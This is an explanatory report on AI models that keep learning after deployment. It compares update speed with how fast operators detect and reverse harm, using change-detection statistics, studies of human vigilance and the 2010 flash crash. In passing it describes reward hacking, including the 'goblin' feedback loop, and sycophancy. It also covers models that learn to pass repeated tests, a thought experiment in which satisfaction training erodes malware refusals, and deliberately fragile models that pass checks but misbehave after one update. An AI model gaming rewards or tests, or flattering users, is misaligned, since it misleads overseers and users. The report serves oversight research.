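# Human detection latency and the update speed of AI systems that keep learning after deployment

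## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

Continual learning means repeatedly changing a model's weights while the model is in use, based on data from that use. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. An operator can release a new version several times a day, but may need days or months to notice that the system's behaviour has gone wrong, and then more time to undo the change. How much harm builds up before then depends on both how fast the model is updated and how fast the operator finds and fixes the problem.

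Few large language models, the systems behind chatbots, keep learning after deployment. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose some of its skill at old tasks when it learns new ones. Most of the well-documented failures in deployed systems therefore had other causes, such as faulty software or a badly chosen ranking formula. Those failures are good evidence of how long people take to notice and reverse a change, but we can infer little from them about how learning itself goes wrong.

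### Training and use, apart and together

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, a program measures how far the model's outputs on a batch of data fall short of what the developer wants, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the shortfall, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The developer periodically saves the weights as a checkpoint, which can later be deployed or used as a fallback.

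The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before evaluation, testers and users work with the same model, and the test results hold until the developer releases a successor. Some companies promise in writing to keep a released model's weights fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name a customer can request refers to one snapshot, and an updated version is released under a new name.

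Continual learning joins training and deployment. While people use the current checkpoint, software records whether they accept, reject or correct its output. A training program converts those reactions into a signal and adjusts the weights. The new checkpoint then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ships new checkpoints as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Without these updates, a coding assistant whose training ended in January lacks information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake however often a user corrects it.

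Training and deployment can merge to different degrees. An operator who updates a model in discrete checkpoints can still put each new version through an evaluation gate, a set of tests it must pass before deployment. But those tests have to be completed within the update cycle.

### Changes outside the weights

A system's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation: adaptation within a single conversation, which is lost when the conversation ends; adaptation through an external store, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions; and adaptation of the system's weights. They call all three continual learning. Limiting the term to weight changes is more useful for comparing remedies, because an operator reverses the other changes by different means.

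A revised prompt is one such change. Anthropic's chat apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises it periodically, but the revisions don't apply to customers who reach the model through its programming interface. Two people using the same weights on the same day can therefore see somewhat different behaviour. Behaviour also depends on the serving software, which includes the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them, and the sampling logic that picks each word. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to this software occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and advises customers who notice an unexpected change in a model whose name hasn't changed to suspect the software first.

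If a system retrieves a harmful document from its memory, the operator can delete the document. A harmful pattern in the weights can't be located and deleted in the same way, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to remove one reliably. The operator can restore an earlier checkpoint, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since. Restoring the checkpoint may not be enough if the memory store and the prompts have changed since it was saved. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that take part in their own improvement, therefore recommends testing the complete configuration that will be deployed, including its retained memory, tool policies and workflows.

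### Feedback loops and reward hacking

In continual learning, a model helps produce its own training data, whereas ordinary training data exist before the model does. Its answers affect what users ask next, which users stay, and what text is available to learn from. If the system chooses its own actions, those choices also determine what it observes. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider prediction harder when this feedback loop is present, because the inputs no longer come from a stable source that testers could sample in advance.

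Reward signals determine how the loop changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score only approximates what the designers want, so the model can earn a high score in ways they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions because doing so improves its score on a measure of complexity.

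A harmless case from OpenAI shows the whole loop. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The steps were these:

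1. Training rewarded a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contained creature words.
3. The words became more frequent in the model's output.
4. OpenAI reused model output as examples for further training.
5. The model produced the words more readily still.

The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate in training samples that did not use the setting. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause. This feedback loop ran across successive releases over several months, and ChatGPT was not updating its weights from live conversations. A system with a five-hour update cycle could repeat the loop several times a day, with each version trained partly on reactions to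 the previous version's habits.

### Why a test result describes one version

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment* follows an imaginary coding assistant through six months of such updates. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Users then object to some refusals, and many of these users are security professionals with a legitimate reason. Training on user satisfaction teaches the model that objections usually come from honest people, so it refuses less. This happens without any attack, and the test report is now out of date because it describes a model that refuses.

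That story is a thought experiment, but its mechanism doesn't depend on unusual assumptions, because the updates alter the same weights that encode refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum essay, adds that developers' safety measures currently have the advantage of coming last, which they lose if a model keeps learning after deployment.

When a model's weights change, more than its safety report lapses. *In-Cell Learning (2026)* lists what a released checkpoint gathers over its working life: a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, integration tests, and perhaps an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one specific set of weights, so the paper treats the loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the binding constraint on continual learning. Monitoring software also depends on the weights. If an operator calibrates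 a monitor on the released checkpoint, it may later raise false alarms about tasks the system has since learned to handle and miss a new kind of failure.

Could thorough testing of one version vouch for the next? Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that it cannot if the testers see only inputs and outputs. Their argument starts from two successive layers of a network, which multiply an input $x$ by the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between them:

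$$W_2A^{-1}AW_1x = W_2W_1x$$

The two networks now give identical answers to every question, so asking more questions cannot distinguish them. But they respond differently to training because the size and direction of a weight update depend on how the network stores the calculation. For a suitable $A$, a single step on harmless data makes the altered network give a forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed the usual tests and misbehaved after one harmless update. They deliberately trained these models to be fragile, so the experiment shows that such models can exist. The proof does not establish how often ordinary training produces them.

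Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal to test every version afresh, but infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. Repeated testing can also become less reliable, because the model may learn to pass the test if the test conversations enter its training data. One proposed partial remedy is a bound on drift, which would require a new evaluation once the model had moved a set distance from the tested version.

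### Update speed, latency and exposure

This report uses four terms to compare how fast a system changes with how fast its operators react. The *update interval* is the time between one deployed version and the next. *Drift* is any change in a deployed system's behaviour from that of the version testers examined, whether or not anyone intended it. *Detection latency* is the time from the start of a harmful change until the operator recognises it, including any days when users complain but the operator remains unconvinced. *Response latency* is the time from that recognition until the change's effects stop, including any search for the cause.

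Drift is the hardest of these to measure. *RADE (2026)*, a framework for deploying language models safely, measures it as the share of requests whose outcome changes between consecutive versions. An outcome is a type of action, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. The measure reveals silent changes of policy, but it misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, since both count as answering. It also compares only consecutive versions. Fourteen successive changes of 1% can leave a system up to 14% away from the version that passed the tests without any single step looking alarming.

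*Exposure* is the number of interactions affected between the start of a harmful change and its end:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{traffic per hour} \times \text{share affected} \times (\text{detection latency} + \text{response latency})$$

The formula adapts one that Google's reliability engineers use for ordinary software. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown estimates the expected yearly loss from a fault by adding the times to detect and repair it, then multiplying the sum by the fault's yearly frequency and the proportion of users affected. Exposure concerns a single event, so its formula uses traffic instead of frequency.

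If a service handles 100,000 requests an hour, a fault spoils 2% of them, and the operator needs 72 hours to notice and 12 to respond, the fault spoils 168,000 requests. Cutting the response time to one hour reduces that to 146,000, while halving the detection latency reduces it to 96,000. This calculation assumes the affected share is constant, which suits a software bug better than a model that is still learning. If the share climbs steadily from zero, the number of bad interactions grows with the square of the total delay, so doubling the delay quadruples it.

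Detection latency also determines how many updates go out before anyone objects. If detection takes three days and the system updates every five hours, that is about 14 updates. Suppose each one shifts behaviour by the same small distance $\delta$. If all $n$ updates push the same way, the total shift is $n\delta$, here $14\delta$. If their directions are random and independent, they partly cancel. The average squared distance is then $n\delta^2$, so the typical shift is about $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$, or $3.7\delta$.

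Real updates combine random and systematic changes. Noise from one batch of user data to the next is roughly random, while a flaw in the reward pushes the model in the same direction at every update until someone fixes it. Even a small steady push eventually moves the model further than the noise does. If the push in each update is one quarter as strong as the noise, their accumulated effects are equal after 16 updates, or a little over three days at five-hour intervals.

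Harm also need not grow in proportion to how far training moves a model's weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse why further training on innocent material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Close to the starting point, the loss of safe behaviour rises with the square of the distance moved along a small set of sensitive directions. Fourteen equal steps along one of them would then do 196 times the damage of one step. In a model with billions of weights, random steps should hardly touch those directions, so many engineers expected unrelated training to be safe. Springer and colleagues show that the path of training can bend towards the sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them. Under their conditions, the loss of safe behaviour early in training grows with the fourth power of training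 time, so doubling the training multiplies the loss by sixteen. Those conditions include a starting model that is already perfect on the safety skill in question, so the exponent can't be used to predict the loss in any particular product, but the result does undercut the assumption that small updates add up to a small change.

### The available controls

A *rate limit* caps how often or how much a system may change in a given period. With one update a day, a three-day detection latency spans three versions instead of 14, though each version may include more learning unless the limit also caps how much the system may change. A *circuit breaker* pauses a system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, which removes the human delay, but only for faults that someone thought to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest breakers that pause or reverse the learning itself.

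*Rollback* restores an earlier version. Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, recommends such measures for ordinary software because they can stop the harm to users before engineers fix the cause. In a system that keeps learning, the operator must also work out which version to restore. With a reliable test for the fault, the operator can find the first bad version among 14 in at most four trials by halving the range each time. Without one, the search adds to the response latency. An *update freeze* keeps the current version in use but stops further changes, which prevents more drift but leaves any existing fault in place.

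Other controls limit how many people receive a bad version. An A/B test gives different versions to different groups of users over the same period and compares the results. Canarying makes the same comparison by releasing a new version to a small group before everyone receives it. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a version that fails 20% of requests is tried on 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is only 1%. The trial has to last long enough for the fault to appear, and Google strongly advises against running several trials at once. If a model updates every five hours, each version can therefore be tried for less than five hours, which is too short to catch a habit that users take days to notice.

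## How long it takes to detect a change

Even a chatbot that is working normally gives some harmful replies, so if a reviewer finds three in one morning, the cause may be chance or a change in the model. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s, originally for factory quality control, and call it sequential or quickest change detection. Their results show how short an operator's detection latency can be for a given number of reviews, not counting the time spent deciding whether an alarm is real.

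### Delay against false alarms

An operator who reacts to every morning of poor results will catch real changes early but raise many false alarms. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) notes that the desire for speed makes one "trigger-happy", while too much caution causes long delays. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this tradeoff with simulated measurements that have a standard deviation of 1 and an average that shifts from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th sample. The shift is too small to see on a plot. A detection procedure with an alarm threshold of 2 found it 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would have found it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

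The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, written $\gamma$, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The tolerable value depends partly on how often real changes happen. If an operator accepts one false alarm every 100 days and a harmful change occurs about once a year, only about one alarm in five is genuine. Staff then have good reason to doubt each alarm, which adds to detection latency.

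### Page's CUSUM procedure

The older method, the Shewhart chart, compares each new measurement or batch with a fixed limit and ignores everything before it. A small rise can stay under the limit in batch after batch. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Each observation $x$ receives a score:

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

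Here $f_0(x)$ is the probability of that observation before the change and $f_1(x)$ its probability afterwards. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are normally harmful and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2%. A harmful reply scores $\ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693$, and a harmless one scores $\ln(0.98/0.99) = -0.0102$, so one harmful reply outweighs 68 harmless ones. The procedure is then:

1. Start the total at zero.
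2. Review a reply and add its score.
3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total has reached the threshold $b$, raise the alarm. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In symbols, the total after $n$ reviews is

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\bigr).$$

Without the reset in step 3, months of good behaviour would build up a large negative total, and new harm could not be detected until its scores had cancelled that total. When the harmful share is 1%, scores average −0.31 per 100 reviews, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 2%, they average +0.39, so the total climbs.

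In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds compared a CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across observations, with a Shewhart chart, which judges each batch separately. They set both methods to give about 17,000 observations between false alarms, with a slight correlation between neighbouring observations. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the Shewhart chart, using batches of 100, needed 1,679 observations on average, and the CUSUM needed 848. CUSUMs are also practical to run at scale. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues mention more than 100,000 in daily use at the chemicals company DuPont.

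### The smallest achievable delay

Page designed the procedure by intuition. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, turned the task into an optimisation problem: among all procedures with an average run of at least $\gamma$ between false alarms, find the one with the smallest average delay in the worst case. "Worst" covers both the moment of the change and everything observed before it. For large $\gamma$, Lorden proved that no procedure can do better than roughly

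$$\text{samples needed} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}$$

and that CUSUM achieves this. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, recount how Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM minimises Lorden's worst-case delay exactly, for any $\gamma$. If the observations are independent and both distributions are known, then, no cleverer analysis of the same data can improve on it. The operator has to collect more data, measure something more informative or accept more false alarms.

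The denominator is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old:

$$D(f_1\,\|\,f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

This is the average score per observation after the change, or how much evidence each review adds. The numerator is the threshold that the total has to reach. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that a threshold of $b = \ln\gamma$ guarantees an average run of at least $\gamma$. The logarithm appears because a false alarm requires a series of misleading observations, and the probability of such a series shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. Making false alarms much rarer therefore adds little delay.

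### A worked example

Suppose harmful replies rise from 1% to 2%, staff review 500 randomly chosen replies a day, and the operator tolerates one false alarm per 100 days. Then $\gamma$ is 50,000 reviews and its natural logarithm is 10.8. The divergence is

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039$$

Dividing gives about 2,800 reviews, or 5.5 days. A system that updates every five hours would release about 26 new versions in that time. Allowing only one false alarm per 1,000 days would add just over a day to the detection time.

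If an automated grader instead reviews 50,000 replies a day, one false alarm per 100 days is one per five million reviews. This raises the logarithm to 15.4 and the number of reviews needed to about 3,900, which the grader completes in under two hours, well within a single update interval.

Both results are cautious, because the formula becomes accurate only as $\gamma$ grows very large. For the case that Mousavi and Reynolds calculated, it predicts about 2,500 observations instead of 848. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky give a sharper bound with additional constants, and since these are also divided by the divergence, they matter most when the change is small. The formula overshoots because its threshold is higher than necessary. Before the change, the total repeatedly starts to climb and falls back, and each failed climb uses up many reviews. If we treat the total as a continuous random motion,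 the run between false alarms and the delay are approximately

$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^{b}-b-1}{D(f_0\,\|\,f_1)}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{b-1+e^{-b}}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}$$

For Mousavi and Reynolds's case, these equations give a delay of about 790 observations, close to their answer. For the staff reviewers, the equations give a threshold of 5.1 instead of 10.8 and a delay of about 1,050 reviews, which is two days or ten updates. The automated grader would need about an hour. An operator could plan on 5.5 days and hope for two, but both are averages, and detection takes longer with an unlucky sample.

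### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes a sudden doubling of a known kind of harm, spread across all users, with perfect graders and a fixed baseline. The table shows how the average delay changes when some of these assumptions fail, with reviews held at 500 a day and false alarms at one per 100 days.

| Situation | Simple formula | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises from 1% to 2% | 5.5 days | 2.1 days |
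| Harm rises from 1% to 1.5% | 20 days | 5.5 days |
| Harm rises from 1% to 1.25% | 74 days | 13 days |
| Staff check each reply for 20 kinds of harm, and one kind doubles | 7.1 days | 3.6 days |
| Graders catch 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5% of the others | 43 days | 9.5 days |
| Harm doubles in one of 20 equal groups of users, each monitored separately | 111 days | 42 days |

**Gradual drift.** Small rises take disproportionately long to detect because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the rise. A system that changes every few hours may reach 2% through many such rises. A CUSUM set to detect 2% does not climb on average until the rate passes 1.44%. If the rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 20 days, it reaches that point after almost nine days and 43 updates. The operator can set the CUSUM to detect a smaller rise, but it then reacts more slowly to a large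 one.

Harm confined to a few users takes longer to detect. If harmful replies double among 5% of users, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%. Even a CUSUM set for that rise would take about 53 days on average to detect it, by the closer estimate. False alarms come every 100 days, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a real change. Monitoring 20 groups of users separately makes the doubling visible again, but each group gets only 25 of the day's 500 reviews, and each can raise a false alarm only once in 2,000 days if the total is to stay at one per 100. The operator can detect the change sooner by reviewing more replies to the users most likely to be harmed, if it guesses correctly who they are.

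**An unknown kind of harm.** To use CUSUM, staff must specify in advance how the changed system will behave. If only the size of the change is unknown, they can use a method from Lorden's 1971 paper, which calculates at each step the size that best fits the data so far and uses it in the score. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for a broad class of distributions and when false alarms are very rare, this method detects a change as quickly as if the size were known beforehand. It requires more computation, since the program has to re-examine past observations instead of updating one number. For harms of different kinds, staff can keep a separate total for each. Checking every reply for 20 kinds adds only a day and a half to the closer estimate, because all 500 reviews count towards every total. This adds much less delay than dividing the reviews among 20 groups of users, but it covers only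 the kinds of harm that staff check for.

**Noisy graders.** With the imperfect graders in the table, flagged replies rise from 5.75% to 6.5%, and most of the flags are mistakes, which makes the change harder to detect. Noisy evaluations also made it harder for Anthropic to detect the decline in Claude's quality in 2025. Clustered errors can cause more frequent false alarms. Mousavi and Reynolds found that a CUSUM designed to run for about 29,000 observations between false alarms ran for only about 7,000 when neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.2. Reviewing several replies from one conversation, or giving a whole morning's replies to one strict reviewer, could produce such a correlation. To prevent the extra false alarms, the operator would have to raise the threshold and accept a longer delay.

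Veeravalli and Banerjee consider it reasonable to treat the distribution before a change as known when changes are rare or when there is time to measure it beforehand. Neither condition holds for a system that updates every five hours. At 500 reviews a day, reviewers check about 104 replies from each version. If 1% of replies are harmful, that sample contains about one harmful reply. Estimating the 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 reviews, or 19 days.

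The operator also has to choose a baseline version. Comparing each version only with its predecessor hides a slow decline, as it does with RADE's measure of drift. Using the version that passed the tests as the baseline shows the whole decline, but the alarm may also go off only because users have started asking about different things.

### Changes that nobody measures

More reviews shorten the delay only if they record something that has changed. Suppose staff mark replies as harmful or harmless using a list of dangerous topics, and the model starts flattering its users. The proportion marked harmful stays at 1%. As Xie and colleagues note, the divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, so the formula divides by zero and the delay has no limit. Increasing reviews from 500 to 50,000 a day does not help, because each review still adds no evidence, and any alarm would be a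 coincidence. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, when it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

An operator can partly guard against this by recording broader signals, such as complaints, reply length or how often users rephrase a question. These signals are less informative about any particular fault, so detection takes longer, but their divergence may at least be above zero. Staff who read replies without a checklist might also notice something new. Psychologists have tested how often people notice rare faults.

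### How reliably people notice rare faults

Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The normal rate of harmful replies in the example is also 1%. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets are present in well below 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026).

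Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards that have become rare. One explanation, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* considers true in some circumstances, is that people get used to answering "absent" and start doing so too quickly.

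Older research on vigilance, meaning sustained attention to rare events, also found that people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a screener can look at an image for as long as necessary. Reviewing chatbot replies is closer to screening, since the text stays on the page. It still differs from searching a picture, so miss rates from screening can't be applied to it directly.

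If reviewers did miss 30% of harmful replies, they would flag 0.7% of replies before the change and 1.4% after it. That is still a doubling, so the closer estimate would rise only from 2.1 days to 2.7. The delay would grow more if the miss rate changed. Suppose reviewers fresh from training miss 7% while the operator is measuring the baseline, but their attention lapses and they miss 30% a few months later, when harm doubles. Flagged replies then rise from 0.93% to only 1.4%, and the estimate rises to 5.7 days. If harm had not increased, the same lapse would have reduced the share of replies flagged, which would look like an improvement.

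Attempts to correct the effect have had limited success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. That change added short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, catch trials, which slip known positive cases into the workload, did no better than having two people screen every image. A chatbot's operator could still use known harmful replies to measure what share reviewers currently miss, so that a drop in flagged replies isn't mistaken for a safer model.

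## The 2010 flash crash and the trading halts adopted after it

Financial markets had to manage machines that outpace human attention before AI developers did. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, an event known as the flash crash. Regulators and exchanges responded with automatic controls, some of which have now been in use for more than a decade. The selling program at the centre of the crash followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so the episode is evidence only about how to stop a fast system.

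### 6 May 2010 by the clock

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, investigated it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September 2010. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the executive summary, which gives the following sequence in New York time.

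Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company that officials identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The company had made its previous sale of this size partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The program it chose on 6 May aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes.

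The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. Each resale counted as volume, and the selling program sped up as volume rose. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 9%, those trades alone would have raised the program's target by some 2,400 contracts a minute, about twelve times the increase in the traders' holdings. The rule used volume as a sign that the market could take more sales, but the program's own selling helped make that sign misleading, and reward hacking has a similar cause.

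The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. Standing orders to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic Stop Logic control paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers began to return. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose.

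The selling program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, kept running and sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51 while prices climbed. The exchange did not need to know the cause of the crash to interrupt it. The pause came four and a half minutes after the steep fall began, whereas the regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation.

Prices of individual shares were disrupted more, partly because of other automatic pauses. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move, so that staff could check for faulty data, losses and breaches of risk limits. The pauses protected each firm but together removed buyers when sellers most needed them. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could cover only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A few sell orders could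 then be matched only with stub quotes, placeholder prices that dealers post far from the market to satisfy a duty to quote. Shares traded for as little as one cent and as much as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

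The cancellation was a partial rollback. An investor who had sold at 70% below the 2:40 price got the shares back, while one who had sold at 50% below did not. The prospect of cancellation had also done some harm earlier in the afternoon. A dealer who buys from one customer and sells to another can lose heavily if the exchange cancels only one of the trades, and firms told the investigators that they weighed this risk when deciding whether to keep trading. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, later urged regulators to set uniform cancellation rules in advance.

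CME Group also disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the program accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. But much of the total volume came from traders passing contracts back and forth, and the program's share of net selling was much larger. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold a little over 80,000 contracts net, and the program's 35,000 made up more than two fifths of that.

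The company credited the five-second pause with the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, and a single event cannot show whether buyers would have returned anyway. But the timing supports its account, because the price was falling faster before the pause than at any other point that day and stopped falling as soon as trading resumed.

### Price swings shorter than a human reaction

Stock prices also make much smaller jumps that end before anyone could notice them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued that markets behave differently once events become too fast for people to intervene. An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes their search for moves of more than 0.8% in a single stock that lasted less than 1.5 seconds and consisted of at least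 ten successive steps in the same direction. They found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day. Moves lasting 100–200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900–1,000.

A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to recognise checkmate, and in many activities people need at least a second to notice a cue and act on it. Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of price moves lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size makes a move rarer by a constant factor. The pattern broke down at similar durations, when they included crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds.

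They explained the change with a model of $N$ traders who choose strategies by looking at the last $m$ price moves. The model has $2^{m+1}$ distinct strategies, and the key quantity is the number of strategies per trader:

$$\eta = \frac{2^{m+1}}{N}$$

If $\eta$ is above 1, few traders share a strategy, so their trades partly cancel and the typical price swing grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$. Very fast programs have time to check only a little of the price history, so $m$ is small, $\eta$ falls below 1, and many traders use the same strategy. Swings then grow in proportion to $N$, so quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the swings instead of doubling them. Similarly, random model updates partly cancel, while updates in one direction add up in proportion to their number.

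Later studies cast doubt on crowding as the main cause. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of these events a single market order accounted for the largest part of the move. A market order trades immediately at whatever price is available, so if few offers are waiting, it can use up those near the current price and execute at a much worse one.

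In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) extended this work to 100 heavily traded US stocks. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although a third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares during a surge of speculative buying. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event. Events were most common just after the regular session opened at 9:30 a.m. and after it closed at 4:00 p.m., when traders cancel many of their standing orders. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that brief shortages of orders explain many of the events, regardless of who is trading, but they did not rule out other mechanisms.

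The best remedy depends on the cause. Greater variety among programs would help if they crowd into the same strategy, while a limit on the price at which an order can execute would help more if orders are scarce. A person can't step in either way, because the definition limits these events to 1.5 seconds. Some of the damage reverses by itself. Braun and colleagues found that prices had almost recovered after a single trade in 25% of events, but had recovered completely within 100 trades in fewer than 40%. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, many market participants have stopped tracking these events because they happen so often.

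### Price bands and automatic halts

The first new control was simple. From June 2010, if the price of a large company's stock moved by 10% within five minutes, the exchanges stopped trading in it for five minutes. This circuit breaker acted only after a trade had gone through at an extreme price, and one mistaken trade could set it off. A 2019 order of the SEC describes its replacement, called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a permitted range and adds a pause in case the price has a good reason to move further. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current rules for regular trading hours:

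1. Software averages the prices of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes to obtain a reference price.
2. It sets a band around that price. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares get wider bands.
3. Exchanges block trades outside the band.
4. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower edge, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper edge, a 15-second limit state begins.
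5. If nobody fills or cancels the order within those 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The band for these shares doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

In 2025 stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times, and only 11% of these led to a pause, which made 10,763 pauses, or about 43 per trading day. Each pause stops trading in one security for five minutes and then ends without anyone having to decide whether the alarm was genuine. Staff who had to investigate 43 alarms a day might soon stop taking them seriously. An automatic response that is brief and disrupts little can therefore have a much more sensitive threshold than one that calls people away from other work.

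The bands limit how fast a price can fall but not how far, because the reference price moves with the market. Suppose a large company's shares fall steadily by 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind, so it is about 2.5% above the current price. The system updates the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, which can widen the gap to about 3.5%. This is still within the 5% band, so after 20 minutes the shares have lost 18% without a pause. Similarly, an operator who compares each version of a model only with its predecessor can miss a large change that builds up in small steps.

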